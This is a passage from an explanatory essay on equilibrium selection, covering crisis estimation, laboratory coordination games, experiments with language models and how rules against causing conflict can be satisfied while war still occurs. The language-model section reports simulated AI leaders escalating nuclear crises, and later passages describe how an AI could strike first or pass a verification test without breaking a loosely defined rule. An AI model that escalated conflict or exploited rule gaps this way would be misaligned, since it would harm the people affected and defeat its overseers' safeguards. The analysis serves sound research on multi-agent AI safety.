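Past behaviour might indicate which equilibrium two states will reach, even if theory can't. A strong enough pattern in how states or people have settled on equilibria would supply what, according to P4, the description of the situation lacks. Researchers have looked for such patterns in records of international crises, laboratory games and, more recently, the choices of language models.

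### Working back from crises to payoffs

A historian can see who made a threat, who backed down and whether there was a war, but not how much each government valued these outcomes. *Revealing Preferences* (Lewis and Schultz 2003) develops a statistical method for inferring these values, or payoffs, from the outcomes. It uses a standard model of a crisis. State A accepts the status quo or challenges state B. If challenged, B concedes or resists. If B resists, A fights or backs down, and backing down may bring an audience cost, a penalty leaders suffer for retreating in public. Each state knows something about its own payoffs that the other does not.

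The method selects the payoffs whose predictions best match the recorded outcomes, so each set of payoffs must give a single prediction. Lewis and Schultz believed that their model always had a single equilibrium. Jo (2011) showed in *Nonuniqueness of the Equilibrium in Lewis and Schultz's Model* that it has several for some payoffs.

This can happen in a simplified version where only A has private information. A gets 0 from the status quo and 4 if B concedes. A's leader may be one of three types.

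| Leader of A | Probability | Payoff from fighting | Payoff from backing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.1 | 1 | −5 |
| Reluctant fighter | 0.5 | −2 | −5 |
| Posturer | 0.4 | −5 | 1 |

A posturer gains popularity from making a threat, even if it later drops the threat. B gets 0 if it concedes, 3 if it resists and A backs down, and −3 if there is a war, so it resists if it thinks A is less than 50 per cent likely to fight.

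If A's leaders expect B to concede, all three types challenge. Since 60 per cent of challengers would fight, B does concede, and there is no war. If they expect B to resist, the reluctant fighter accepts the status quo, because a war would be worse. Only hawks and posturers then challenge, and one in five of them would fight, so B does resist. Both patterns are equilibria, as is one in which B chooses at random. With the same payoffs, the chance that a challenge leads to war is 0 in the first equilibrium and 0.2 in the second.

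Suppose that A had 100 opportunities to challenge B and took 50 of them, B resisted every time, and there were 10 wars. The second equilibrium fits this record exactly. But if a computer program tries the correct payoffs and finds the first equilibrium, it will predict 100 challenges and no resistance, so it will reject those payoffs and end up with wrong ones. More data may not help. In Jo's simulations of games with several equilibria, the estimates did not always approach the true values as the number of observations grew.

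In *Estimating signaling games in international relations*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2019) found that multiple equilibria can cause trouble for estimation even if the real crises had only one equilibrium. The usual methods search for the payoffs that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data given a set of payoffs. During this search, the program has to try many other payoffs, some of which may produce several equilibria. Where there are several, the likelihood has no single value, and it can jump when a tiny change in the payoffs adds or removes an equilibrium. In their simulations, the usual methods often failed to recover the true payoffs, however large the sample and whether or not the true game had several equilibria.

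They proposed three estimators that use the data to find the equilibrium as well as the payoffs. The simplest measures how often each state threatens, resists and fights, treats those frequencies as the states' beliefs about each other, and looks for the payoffs that best explain their choices. The second repeats this process, replacing the frequencies with the model's predictions until the predictions match the beliefs used to produce them. The third searches for payoffs and choice probabilities together, and requires them to form an equilibrium. In the example above, all three would use the fact that B always resisted, which rules out the equilibrium in which B concedes.

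Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco applied their estimators to economic sanctions and found a U-shaped relationship that older methods had missed. Leaders are most likely to threaten sanctions when their audience costs are either low or high. This makes sense if leaders with low audience costs lose little by bluffing, while high audience costs make a threat believable. How a researcher treats multiple equilibria can therefore affect whether they conclude that a change in audience costs makes threats more or less likely.

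### What a record of disputes can establish

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), the same two political scientists had already fitted a model with many periods to monthly records of real disputes from 1993 to 2007. In the model, two countries each choose a peaceful, crisis-level or war-level action every month, and the more hostile of the two actions determines whether they start the next month in peace, crisis or war. Where the payoffs allowed several equilibria, they used the ones that made the recorded disputes most likely.

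Raising a country's audience costs made that country more likely to start disputes in 81 per cent of cases, counting each pair of countries once from each side. In 75 per cent of cases, its opponent backed down more often. But opponents also became more reluctant to start disputes with it. When both countries' audience costs rose equally, 80 per cent of pairs became more peaceful in the long run.

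The results also suggest that aggressive acts are substitutes in peacetime and complements during a crisis or war. Expecting the other side to escalate tended to deter a country from escalating in peacetime, but encouraged it to escalate further once there was a crisis or war. If that is right, a show of strength may be safer in peacetime than during a crisis, and neither the stag hunt nor chicken describes a pair of rivals at all times.

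Data can sometimes show that different pairs of players are in different equilibria. De Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, gives a numerical example that we can apply to two states with private doubts about attacking. It has three equilibria, in which each state attacks with a probability of about 0.05, 0.20 or nearly 1. Suppose half of all pairs play the first and half play the last. Each state then attacks in about 52 per cent of cases, and both attack in about 50 per cent. If all pairs were in one equilibrium, with each state attacking at the same overall rate and the states' private doubts independent, both would attack in only about 27 per cent. A correlation like this is evidence of several equilibria, unless a hidden factor affects both states, such as the value of a disputed oil field.

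None of this evidence determines which equilibrium would follow a new action. In the missile example, a long record of peace would show that the two states were in the peaceful equilibrium before the deployment. That would rule out the possibility that the missiles prevent a war, but they could still cause one or make no difference.

### Bounds on the effect of an action

Some economists use partial identification, which means working out every conclusion that is consistent with the data without guessing how people select an equilibrium. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains that researchers start with the data and the weakest assumptions, gradually add stronger ones, and report how much each one narrows the range of answers. Readers can then see how much of a conclusion comes from the data.

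De Paula illustrates the method with an example that Boyan Jovanovic published in 1989, which we can turn into a small model of war. Two states each decide whether to attack. A state that attacks suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and it gains *d* only if the other state attacks too. The two losses are independent, and all values are equally likely. The states know both losses, but the researcher knows neither. Peace is always an equilibrium. War is also an equilibrium if neither loss is above *d*, which happens with probability *d*².

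Suppose that 9 per cent of a very large number of crises ended in war. War must have been an equilibrium in at least 9 per cent of them, so *d* is at least 0.3. It could be 0.3 if states fight whenever war is an equilibrium, 0.6 if they fight in a quarter of the crises where war is an equilibrium, or 0.9 if they fight in a ninth of them. Observing more crises of the same kind would not narrow this range.

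Now suppose we know from other evidence that *d* is 0.6, and a government is considering a weapon that would raise it to 0.7. The weapon would make war an equilibrium in 49 per cent of crises instead of 36 per cent. Its predicted effect on how often war occurs depends on what we assume about equilibrium selection.

| Assumption about selection | Crises ending in war with the weapon | Effect of the weapon, in percentage points |
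|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 49 per cent | −9 to +40 |
| A crisis keeps its outcome if its possible outcomes stay the same | 9 to 22 per cent | 0 to +13 |
| States still fight in a quarter of the crises in which war is an equilibrium | 12.25 per cent | +3.25 |

The assumption in the middle row is similar to the "closest possible world" principle for causal games. It leaves the outcome open only in the 13 per cent of crises where war is possible with the weapon but not without it. The assumption in the last row gives an exact answer, but it presupposes that the weapon doesn't change how readily states settle on war, which may be exactly what critics of a deployment worry about. Morris and Shin argue more generally that policy conclusions from such models are "only as secure as the equilibrium chosen".

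The example took *d* as known. The economist Elie Tamer found a way to estimate payoffs without knowing the selection rule, using cases in which one player's choice does not depend on the other's. Ciliberto and Tamer used a related idea to study which airlines fly which routes. They found that distance makes a route much less attractive to Southwest but slightly more attractive to the traditional carriers. Southwest is therefore unlikely to enter a very long route whatever its rivals do, so the rivals' decisions there are better evidence of their own payoffs. Studying crises in which one state was too weak to attack could similarly help to measure the other state's payoffs, but it wouldn't show which equilibrium two strong states would play.

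Researchers can sometimes partly test a selection rule. Hoshino and Yanagi (2018), in *Treatment Effect Models with Strategic Interaction in Treatment Decisions*, studied how smoking, drinking and similar behaviour by teenagers and their best friends affects school grades. Each friend's behaviour encourages the other's, so for some pairs both "neither does it" and "both do it" are equilibria. To get a single estimate, they assumed that such pairs select an equilibrium at random with some probability. They proved that this assumption has consequences that researchers can check against the data, but passing the check would not guarantee that the same probabilities hold after a new policy.

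Bounds can be enough for a decision if they don't overlap. Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, asked which households in Indian villages should receive information about small loans, when households are more likely to borrow if their neighbours do. The method makes no assumption about which equilibrium is played and chooses the plan that does best in its worst equilibrium. In all 16 villages where neighbours influenced each other in this way, the worst result under Wang's plan was better than the best result under the plan a local organisation had used. In the missile example the bounds overlap, so it fails this test, as it failed the similar one for causal games.

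### Whether a selection rule survives a new policy

A simpler way to predict the effect of an action is to look at what happened under similar conditions before and assume that the same relationship will hold again. For exposed missiles, one would compare past crises with and without them. The economists Canen and Song call this a decomposition-based prediction. In *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, they prove that it matches the prediction from a full game-theoretic model if there is only one equilibrium, the policy changes only a publicly known part of the payoffs, and the new payoffs are within the range the data cover.

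If there are several equilibria, the prediction also requires that players select among them as they did before wherever the policy leaves the set of equilibria for given payoffs unchanged. Canen and Song defend this condition by arguing that any change in selection would have to come from outside the game. That is true, but such changes need not be rare. A river on the map and a trusted institute's announcement are both outside the payoff table, and both can change which equilibrium people expect.

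Canen and Song checked one prediction against events. The Wright Amendment, a law restricting flights from Love Field airport in Dallas, was repealed in 2014. From data collected before the repeal, their method predicted the later entry decisions of Southwest and United Airlines well. Ciliberto and Tamer had studied the same repeal earlier without choosing a selection rule, and could report only the highest probability with which each airline might enter. In simulations where the selection rule changed, Canen and Song's predictions were only slightly wrong for small policy changes, but the errors grew with the size of the change in selection.

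This is good evidence that selection can be stable in a familiar market with many similar routes, but weaker evidence about a new kind of missile. De Paula warns that an estimated selection rule is especially likely to change with policy, because a policy may create a focal point. He also describes a study of stock analysts' recommendations. Before New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating the analysts' conflicts of interest, there were several equilibria, and in one of them analysts' ratings were much more optimistic than those they gave afterwards. A rule estimated only from the earlier period might have predicted the later ratings badly.

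### People in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs themselves and have many groups play the same game. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) did this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Seven groups of 14 to 16 people, 107 in total, played for ten rounds. In every round each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

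0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (the person's own number).

Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is, and payoff dominance selects 7. Each person gets $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. But someone who chooses 7 when another person chooses 1 gets only $0.10.

In the first round, 31 per cent of players chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. By the tenth round, 72 per cent chose 1. The experimenters announced the lowest number after each round, so one cautious person was enough to make the others more cautious. When people played in fixed pairs instead, 12 of the 14 pairs ended up choosing 7.

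The formula for the payoffs was the same in both cases, so the size of the group made the difference. Suppose you expect each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, independently. In a pair, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 if the other person is more than 50 per cent likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, each of the 14 others would have to be more than 95 per cent likely to choose 7. A crisis that involves many governments may therefore be more dangerous than one between two, even if each government is just as trustworthy.

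History can also matter. In a 1991 experiment, the same researchers paid groups of nine people according to the median choice instead of the lowest. The groups tended to stay at the median they reached in the first round, so an observer could have predicted later rounds very well from the first one, but not from the payoffs.

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports an experiment in which participants chose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid out only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions everyone knew the exact value of the risky payment, so there were several equilibria. In others each participant saw that value with a private error, so the theory of global games predicted only one equilibrium.

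Behaviour was about equally predictable in both kinds of session. Most people took the risk only when its value was above some threshold, and when the payoffs changed, the threshold moved in the direction the theory predicts. But people took the risk more readily than the theory predicts, especially when the value was public. Their choices lay between the global-games equilibrium and the payoff-dominant one.

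This result makes selection look less arbitrary than the list of equilibria suggests. It also gives some support to the view that a deployment which raises the reward for surprise attack makes war more likely, since people respond to such changes even when the equilibria stay the same. However, people do not switch exactly where risk dominance implies they should, which is at *t* = 3 in the missile example. A population that leaned towards payoff dominance would switch at a higher value, and if that value were above 4, it would remain at peace after the deployment.

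Framing can affect people's choices as much as payoffs do, as the river did in Schelling's map experiment. A laboratory measurement of how often people reach a peaceful equilibrium therefore applies only to people who see the game in a similar way.

Experimenters can also ask players what they expect, which historians usually can't. Tingley and Wang (2010) did this in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, while people played a crisis bargaining game in which neither player knew the other's type. They used a quadratic scoring rule, which rewards accurate estimates. For example, a player who states a probability *r* might lose (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects an average loss of 0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*², which is smallest when *r* is 0.7, so players minimize their expected loss by stating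 what they believe.

If we could measure two governments' beliefs in this way before a deployment, we would know whether each was above the threshold of 0.4 or of 2/3. We might then have a well-supported answer to the question about the missiles, provided the deployment did not itself change those beliefs.

### Language models

Researchers can also have language models play the same games, and can repeat each game as often as they like. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two stag hunts. In the standard version, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both are cautious. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Cooperating is better if the other player is more than 2/3 likely to cooperate, the same threshold as in the missile example when *t* is 4. In the riskier version, the threshold is 3/4.

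In both versions payoff dominance selects cooperation and risk dominance selects caution, so a single choice can distinguish between the two rules. But cautious choices in these games would not show that a model follows risk dominance, because a model that is always cautious would make the same choices. Showing that also requires a stag hunt with a threshold below one half, such as the missile example with *t* at 2, where risk dominance selects cooperation. The study found that models from different companies and generations behaved alike in competitive games but differed in how much they cooperated. A rate of cooperation measured on one model may therefore be of little use in predicting how much its successor cooperates.

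*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which two agents each choose between making a costly query and relying on local work. Both get 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. If only one queries, it gets −0.10 and the other gets 0.50. An agent should therefore query only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its partner will. If a developer raised the cost of a query from 0.10 to between 0.15 and 0.30, the game would change from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual querying would no longer be an equilibrium even though both agents would still prefer it to neither querying.

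The wording of a game can also affect what models choose. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models and the Role of Game Structure Versus Contextual Framing*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) gave older models the stag hunt, chicken and two other games, presented as different social situations, such as a diplomatic meeting or a conversation between friends. GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the situation described, while GPT-4's depended more on the payoffs. Even a model that handles payoffs well may therefore need testing under several descriptions of the same game. The 2026 study of cooperation took a similar precaution in another coordination game, swapping the labels of the two options to check whether models simply preferred one label.

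Simulated crises are closer to the missile example but harder to interpret, because nobody knows what payoffs the models act on. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Threats provoked escalation more often than they produced compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. This doesn't show whether the models had settled on a warlike equilibrium, because they may have treated the simulation as a contest in which escalation was the best response whatever the opponent did.

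The mix of models also affects the outcome. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a game in which a group must collect enough contributions to avoid the risk of a shared loss. At moderate and high risk, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the best result for the group when it played with copies of itself. Qwen3-235B contributed less than the other models in its group and so earned a higher payoff. If users copy whichever model does best within a single group, Qwen3-235B spreads, and groups reach their target less often than they would with randomly chosen models. In larger populations, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spreads instead at moderate and high risk. These results held up under several checks but changed when the researchers removed one of the candidate models.

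Group size may affect language models in other ways. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which studies stag hunts in which some of the public information is false, cites earlier work showing that whether models reach agreement depends on how many there are and how they interact. As with people, a result for two players may not hold for a large group.

### From frequencies to a probability of war

Past frequencies support a probability of conflict in a new case if the past cases were similar to it and the action does not change how players form their expectations. Laboratory games can meet both conditions, and the airline routes in Dallas apparently did. The first deployment of a new missile near a rival's border probably meets neither.

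The small number of past cases also limits what can be inferred from them. Suppose historians found 30 comparable and independent deployments, none of which led to war. If the true risk were 9.5 per cent per deployment, there would still be a one in twenty chance of such a record. The record would be good evidence against the view that deployments usually lead to war, but it would not establish that the next one was safe. Real deployments are not independent, since governments remember earlier ones and may expect the same result again.

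Researchers can run a language model through the same situation many times, so cases are not scarce. If a model never attacked in 3,000 independent runs of the missile example, the same calculation would put its risk of attacking at no more than about 0.1 per cent. A developer could reasonably use that figure for the same model with the same instructions and the same kind of opponent, but would have to measure the risk again if the model, wording or opponent changed.

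## Rules that forbid causing conflict

Two governments, or two AI systems acting for them, can both obey the instruction "do not take actions that lead to conflict" and still go to war. In the war equilibrium of the missile example, each side attacks because it expects the other to attack. If either side had not attacked, the other would have attacked anyway, and one side's attack is enough for conflict. Neither side's attack therefore led to the conflict in the but-for sense, so neither side broke the rule.

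A rule against causing conflict forbids a state from attacking a rival that would otherwise have held its fire. But if two states each expect the other to attack, both can fight while complying with the rule, without lying, misreading it or looking for a loophole. Two states that trust each other can also comply with it and stay at peace.

### Whiff and Poof

The same problem arises for act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagines a world with only two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each can push a button or leave it alone, and neither can influence the other. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the world as a whole.

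| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If Whiff and Poof both push, each acts rightly, because leaving the button alone would have reduced the value from 10 to 0. If neither pushes, each also acts rightly, because pushing alone would have reduced it from 6 to 0. Regan calls act utilitarianism "indeterminate" because everyone can satisfy it in different ways that produce outcomes of different value. This problem is separate from the difficulty of applying the theory, since Whiff and Poof can apply it perfectly and still produce 6 units of value instead of 10.

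J. L. Mackie argued that rational, well-meaning agents who know the facts and each other's goodwill would act as if they had agreed on the best result, which here means that both push. Regan accepts that in some sense both should obviously push, but he points out that Mackie's argument never mentions the act-utilitarian principle. If Poof leaves the button alone, for whatever reason, that principle requires Whiff to do the same.

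Regan wanted a theory that is "adaptable", meaning that the people who satisfy it, however many there are, produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proved that no theory that judges people only by their acts can guarantee this. In the buttons case, suppose that such a theory existed and that neither agent pushes. They can't both satisfy the theory, because together they could have produced 10, so at least one of them, say Poof, fails to satisfy it. If the theory always permits at least one act, Poof would have satisfied it by pushing while Whiff did not, which produces 0. But Poof could then have produced 6 by not pushing, and the two together could have produced 10 by both pushing, so the guarantee fails whether or not Whiff also satisfies the theory.

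His remedy, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore also covers people's attitudes and beliefs. An agent has to be ready to co-operate, work out who else is ready and understands the situation, and find out how the rest will behave. The agent then identifies the best plan for the co-operators and does its part. If nobody else will co-operate, this amounts to ordinary act utilitarianism. If Whiff and Poof recognise each other as co-operators, both push.

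Whiff has the difficult task of judging whether Poof is willing to co-operate and whether Poof has judged Whiff correctly. Regan argues that this need not be circular. Still, if each mistook the other for a non-co-operator, both might leave their buttons alone. Two hostile governments, or two programs from competing companies, could easily make that mistake.

### Replies to Regan

Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, thinks this elaborate theory is unnecessary. If neither agent pushes, he would say that each acts rightly but the two together act wrongly, because together they could have done better. This isn't contradictory, since people who are each weak may be strong together. It also doesn't imply that anyone deserves blame, because Parfit thinks only individuals can be blameworthy.

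In the missile example, we could similarly say that the two states together caused a war that neither caused alone. That seems the right description of the war equilibrium, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do, and Parfit doesn't think it needs to. He argues that in practice each agent should predict what the other will do and choose the act with the best expected result. If Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not, pushing is worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3. The best outcome is also a focal point.

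A focal point need not be the best outcome. Parfit describes two rescuers who cannot communicate and must choose among three options. They save nine people if both choose A, ten if both choose B, ten if both choose C, and nobody if they choose differently. A is the obvious choice because no other option has the same payoff.

Parfit admits that cases like Whiff and Poof's are easy. If each assumes that the other is equally likely to do either act, each will expect better results from doing their part in the better equilibrium. With the missiles in place, the same assumption favours attacking. Hayward makes the same point about altruists in *Doing Our “Best”?*. Suppose that many graduates could together win a valuable political reform, but that each would do more good by giving to charity if few others joined the campaign. If each assumes that the others are equally likely to campaign or to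 give, each will expect too few to join and will give to charity.

Agents could instead reason as a team, asking what they should all do and then doing their parts. But that is best only if enough of the others reason as a team too, so they face the same problem again in choosing how to reason. Hayward concludes that when many agents are trying to do what is best, there is often "no unique fact of the matter" about what that is. He proposes a political solution, arguing that societies need norms that make people co-operate by default, so that each person can safely expect the others to co-operate.

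Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, goes further, arguing that a person can have a reason to play a part in a good joint plan even when nobody else is willing to. On this view, unilateral arms reduction gets some of its value from being part of a possible universal disarmament. This reason can conflict with reasons based on the act's own consequences, so Woodard isn't committed to recklessness. In the missile example, a state that holds fire alone gets 0 instead of 2 and prevents nothing, which may well outweigh its reason to play its part.

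Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen survey this debate in a paper in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (Campbell and Torpman 2024). They report that nobody else adopted Regan's decision procedure, although many writers add a co-operative attitude, or an invitation to co-operate, to the agents' options. Bykvist and Jensen object that this risks replacing the original problem with a different one. Whiff and Poof cannot influence each other, so neither can persuade the other to co-operate. Even if one could, the invitation might fail or use up too much of the benefit. If persuading Poof to push used up 5 of the 10 units, leaving both buttons alone would be better.

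Some groups can escape a bad pattern gradually. Frank Jackson imagined commuters who all drive at 80 kilometres an hour when 60 would be safer. A driver who slowed to 60 alone would cause dangerous overtaking. Mark Budolfson, in the same collection, replies that each driver could slow down slightly, so that the traffic reached 60 in safe steps. This is impossible in a stampede, because anyone who slows down is trampled. States can withdraw missiles in stages, but deciding whether to strike first is more like the stampede.

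Parfit also distinguishes two ways a group can be stuck. On a "lower peak", anyone who changes course alone makes things worse, as Whiff or Poof would by pushing alone. In a "hill valley", changing course alone makes no difference. If avoiding conflict were all that mattered, the war equilibrium would be a hill valley, because the conflict happens whether or not one state stops. The simple rule "never attack" would then be adaptable in Regan's sense. If everyone obeyed it there would be peace, and a state that obeyed it alone would not add to the conflict. But once the state's own losses count, the war equilibrium is a lower peak, and obeying the rule alone means accepting defeat. The rule also does not cover whether to deploy the missiles.

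### Four versions of the rule

Two possible rewordings of the instruction use the senses of "leads to conflict" that need no selection rule. A third limits the probability of conflict, and a fourth applies to an agent's whole policy. The table shows which options each version allows in the missile example. The last row assumes that a state's policy is to hold fire and that its rival knows this and responds rationally.

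| An option is forbidden if | No deployment | *t* rises to 4 | *t* rises to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conflict follows in some equilibrium | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| conflict follows in every equilibrium | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| the probability of conflict exceeds a limit | Depends on the selection rule | Depends on the selection rule | Forbidden |
| the agent's whole policy leads to conflict | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

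Forbidding anything that leads to conflict in some equilibrium makes most sense when war would be a catastrophe and the agent has a safe alternative. If mutual attack without the missiles gave each side −1, peace would be the only equilibrium without them. The rule would then forbid a state to deploy the missiles but allow it not to. But in the original example, the state breaks the rule whether it deploys the missiles or not. One could add that an agent whose options are all forbidden should take the least dangerous one, but that requires a way to rank the dangers.

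If the rule forbids only actions that lead to conflict in every equilibrium, an agent can work out its duties without guessing what others expect, and nobody can condemn an action merely because a rival might panic. This is a reasonable standard for punishment, because people should be able to know in advance what the law forbids. But it is a very weak precaution. It allows a deployment that raises *t* to 4.9, although each state would then be better off holding fire only if it were more than 95 per cent confident that the other would too.

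A limit on the probability of conflict avoids both extremes and lets an agent accept a small risk for a large benefit. It also requires someone to state the selection rule openly. But the choice of selection rule can determine whether an action is permitted, as it does here with a limit of 0.6.

| Selection rule | Chance of war without the missiles | Chance of war with them (*t* = 4) | Allowed options |
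|---|---|---|---|
| Risk dominance | 0 | 1 | Only not deploying |
| Peace and war equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | Both |
| Peace, war and the mixed equilibrium equally likely | 0.61 | 0.52 | Only deploying |
| Each state's confidence equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.89 | Neither |

A real limit would be far lower, and at 1 per cent the last three selection rules would forbid both options. An agent that could choose its own selection rule could justify almost anything, so somebody else should choose the rule before the agent has a particular action in mind. Evidence about how similar agents behave, such as experiments with language models, can support the choice of rule if the new case is close enough to the cases studied.

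Judging the whole policy means considering what the agent will do after it deploys. Suppose a state deploys the missiles but lets its rival verify that it will never fire first. With *t* at 4, the rival's best response is then to hold fire too. With *t* at 6, even a fully credible promise to hold fire fails, because the rival gets 6 from attacking. A state that refused the missiles but secretly planned a first strike would start a war, yet a rule about deployments alone might allow its refusal and forbid the peaceful state's deployment. The policy also includes public statements, which matters because a warning of war can come true because people believe it.

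This version is probably the best of the four when a rival can inspect the agent's policy. If the rival can't, or doesn't believe what it sees, a state that holds fire may be attacked. The rule can also favour bullies. In the rival-claimants game, an agent committed to claiming the asset every time leads to no conflict with a rational opponent, which defers and gets nothing, so the bully's policy passes the test and earns 9. Two developers could each build such an agent, test it against opponents that adapt, and find no conflict, but the two agents would clash every time they met.

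### What a program can check

Computer scientists can answer some of these questions automatically. In model checking, a program tests whether a model of a system has a stated property, such as "no attack ever occurs". Rational verification extends this to systems of several agents whose strategies form an equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies E-Nash, the question of whether at least one Nash equilibrium has the property. The program EVE, presented in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020), can check whether a property holds in some equilibrium or in all of them.

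In the missile example, somebody attacks in some equilibria when *t* is 2 or 4 and in all equilibria when *t* is 6. A program could therefore apply either of the first two versions of the rule, but it could not predict which equilibrium two states would play at *t* = 4.

The user also has to supply the players' goals or payoffs. If *t* is really 6 and the user enters 4, the program will find a peaceful equilibrium that exists only in the user's model. Finding out what rival governments want is usually much harder than checking the four cells of a payoff table.

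Checking is also hard for larger systems. When goals and properties can be any statements in a standard logic of time, rational verification is "2EXPTIME-complete". In the worst case, the work can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the problem, which is about 4 billion steps for *n* = 5 and about 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. Gutierrez and colleagues found that some cases take much less computation. If goals and properties all have the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening", a program can finish in polynomial time for a fixed number of players. But they also report that when players have imperfect information, as rivals in a crisis nearly always do, the problem is undecidable, so no program can answer correctly in every case.

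A program that looks for Nash equilibria might also report a peaceful one that depends on a bluff. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) studies subgame-perfect equilibrium, a refinement that rules this out by requiring the players' plans to remain an equilibrium after any possible sequence of moves.

Brice also treats rational verification as a test of one agent's strategy against every rational response to it, which is close to judging the agent's whole policy. In some games, however, a strategy may leave the other players with no rational response. It is then trivially true that every rational response is peaceful, so an agent could pass the test by making rational behaviour impossible for everyone else. To prevent this, Brice proposes requiring the property being tested to hold against every response that is as rational as possible.

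These methods have hardly been applied to language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known work that applies formal verification to the protocols such agents use to negotiate. It uses a lighter method that checks messages against fixed conditions while the agents are running. This can catch messages that break the protocol, but two agents can exchange only valid messages and still settle on a bad equilibrium.

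### Agents built separately

The two bullies in the rival-claimants game show why testing each agent alone may not be enough. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats the agents that different developers deploy as moves in a game between the developers. Ideally, the agents would together produce a result that is good and fair by some agreed standard, and no developer would gain by deploying a different agent. Several combinations of agents may meet both conditions. If two developers build their agents for different combinations, the result can be terrible.

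This can happen even if both agents are fair. Suppose two agents play the rival-claimants game repeatedly, and each developer has trained its agent to take turns. The agent playing as player 1 has learned that player 1 claims in odd-numbered rounds, while the agent playing as player 2 has learned that player 2 does. Both therefore claim in odd rounds, losing 1 each, and defer in even rounds, getting 0. Each averages −0.5 per round, but would have averaged 4.5 if they had shared either convention.

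Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describe an experiment with the same structure. They trained one version of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither convention was unsafe by itself. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and agents with time to talk could agree on a side, but drivers often don't have that time.

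Clifton's second problem is that agents may start with different probabilities. Suppose one agent threatens another. The target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out, so it should give in if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above 0.2. The threatening agent assumes that the target puts this chance at 0.5, so it commits to the threat. But the target puts it at 0.1 and refuses, and the threatening agent carries out the threat, harming both. If they had started with the same estimate, the threatening agent would have known whether its threat would work.

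Clifton suggests that developers should co-ordinate before they deploy their agents. If they can't agree on complete designs, they could at least agree on how their agents will bargain and estimate probabilities when the stakes are highest. For a rule against causing conflict, the developers' agreement may therefore matter more than how each developer words its own agent's instruction.

Critics object that this is just ordinary uncertainty about the other player. If an agent knew exactly what its partner would do, it could choose the best response without having to select an equilibrium. On this view, the remedy is to learn more about likely partners and to design agents that can cope with many kinds.

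That is good advice when the partner's behaviour is already fixed. In the turn-taking example, an agent that discovers the other's convention can switch to it, and both will then average 4.5. But if both agents discover the mismatch and both switch, they clash again. Also, when both developers are still choosing their designs, neither has a finished partner to learn about, and each developer's best choice depends on the other's. A flexible agent can often repair a mismatch, but this works best if the developers have also decided which agent will adapt.

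Developers who want to forbid "conflict" also have to agree on what the word means. Hammond and colleagues use it for any outcome, among agents with partly different goals, that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. This definition covers wars as well as failures such as overfishing, but it gives some surprising results in the games used here. If both rival claimants defer, there is conflict in this sense, because one of them could have had the asset without making the other worse off. With *t* at 6, a surprise attack on a state that holds its fire is not conflict, because no other outcome gives the attacker as much as 6. An AI system could therefore strike first without breaking a rule that used this definition.

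The same report discusses principles for choosing among equilibria, such as treating players in the same position alike or dividing gains by an agreed formula. It acknowledges that whether the "right" equilibrium can always be identified is disputed. These principles could still serve as conventions if developers agreed to use the same ones.

Agents that are copies of each other may need less help avoiding conflict. The report describes an argument that an agent facing a close copy should expect it to make the same choice. In the missile example, the agent would then expect a payoff of 5 if it holds fire and 2 if it attacks, whatever the value of *t*. The excuse that one side could not have prevented the war alone also looks weaker if both sides run the same program. Decision theorists disagree about this reasoning because one copy's choice may be evidence of the other's without causing it.

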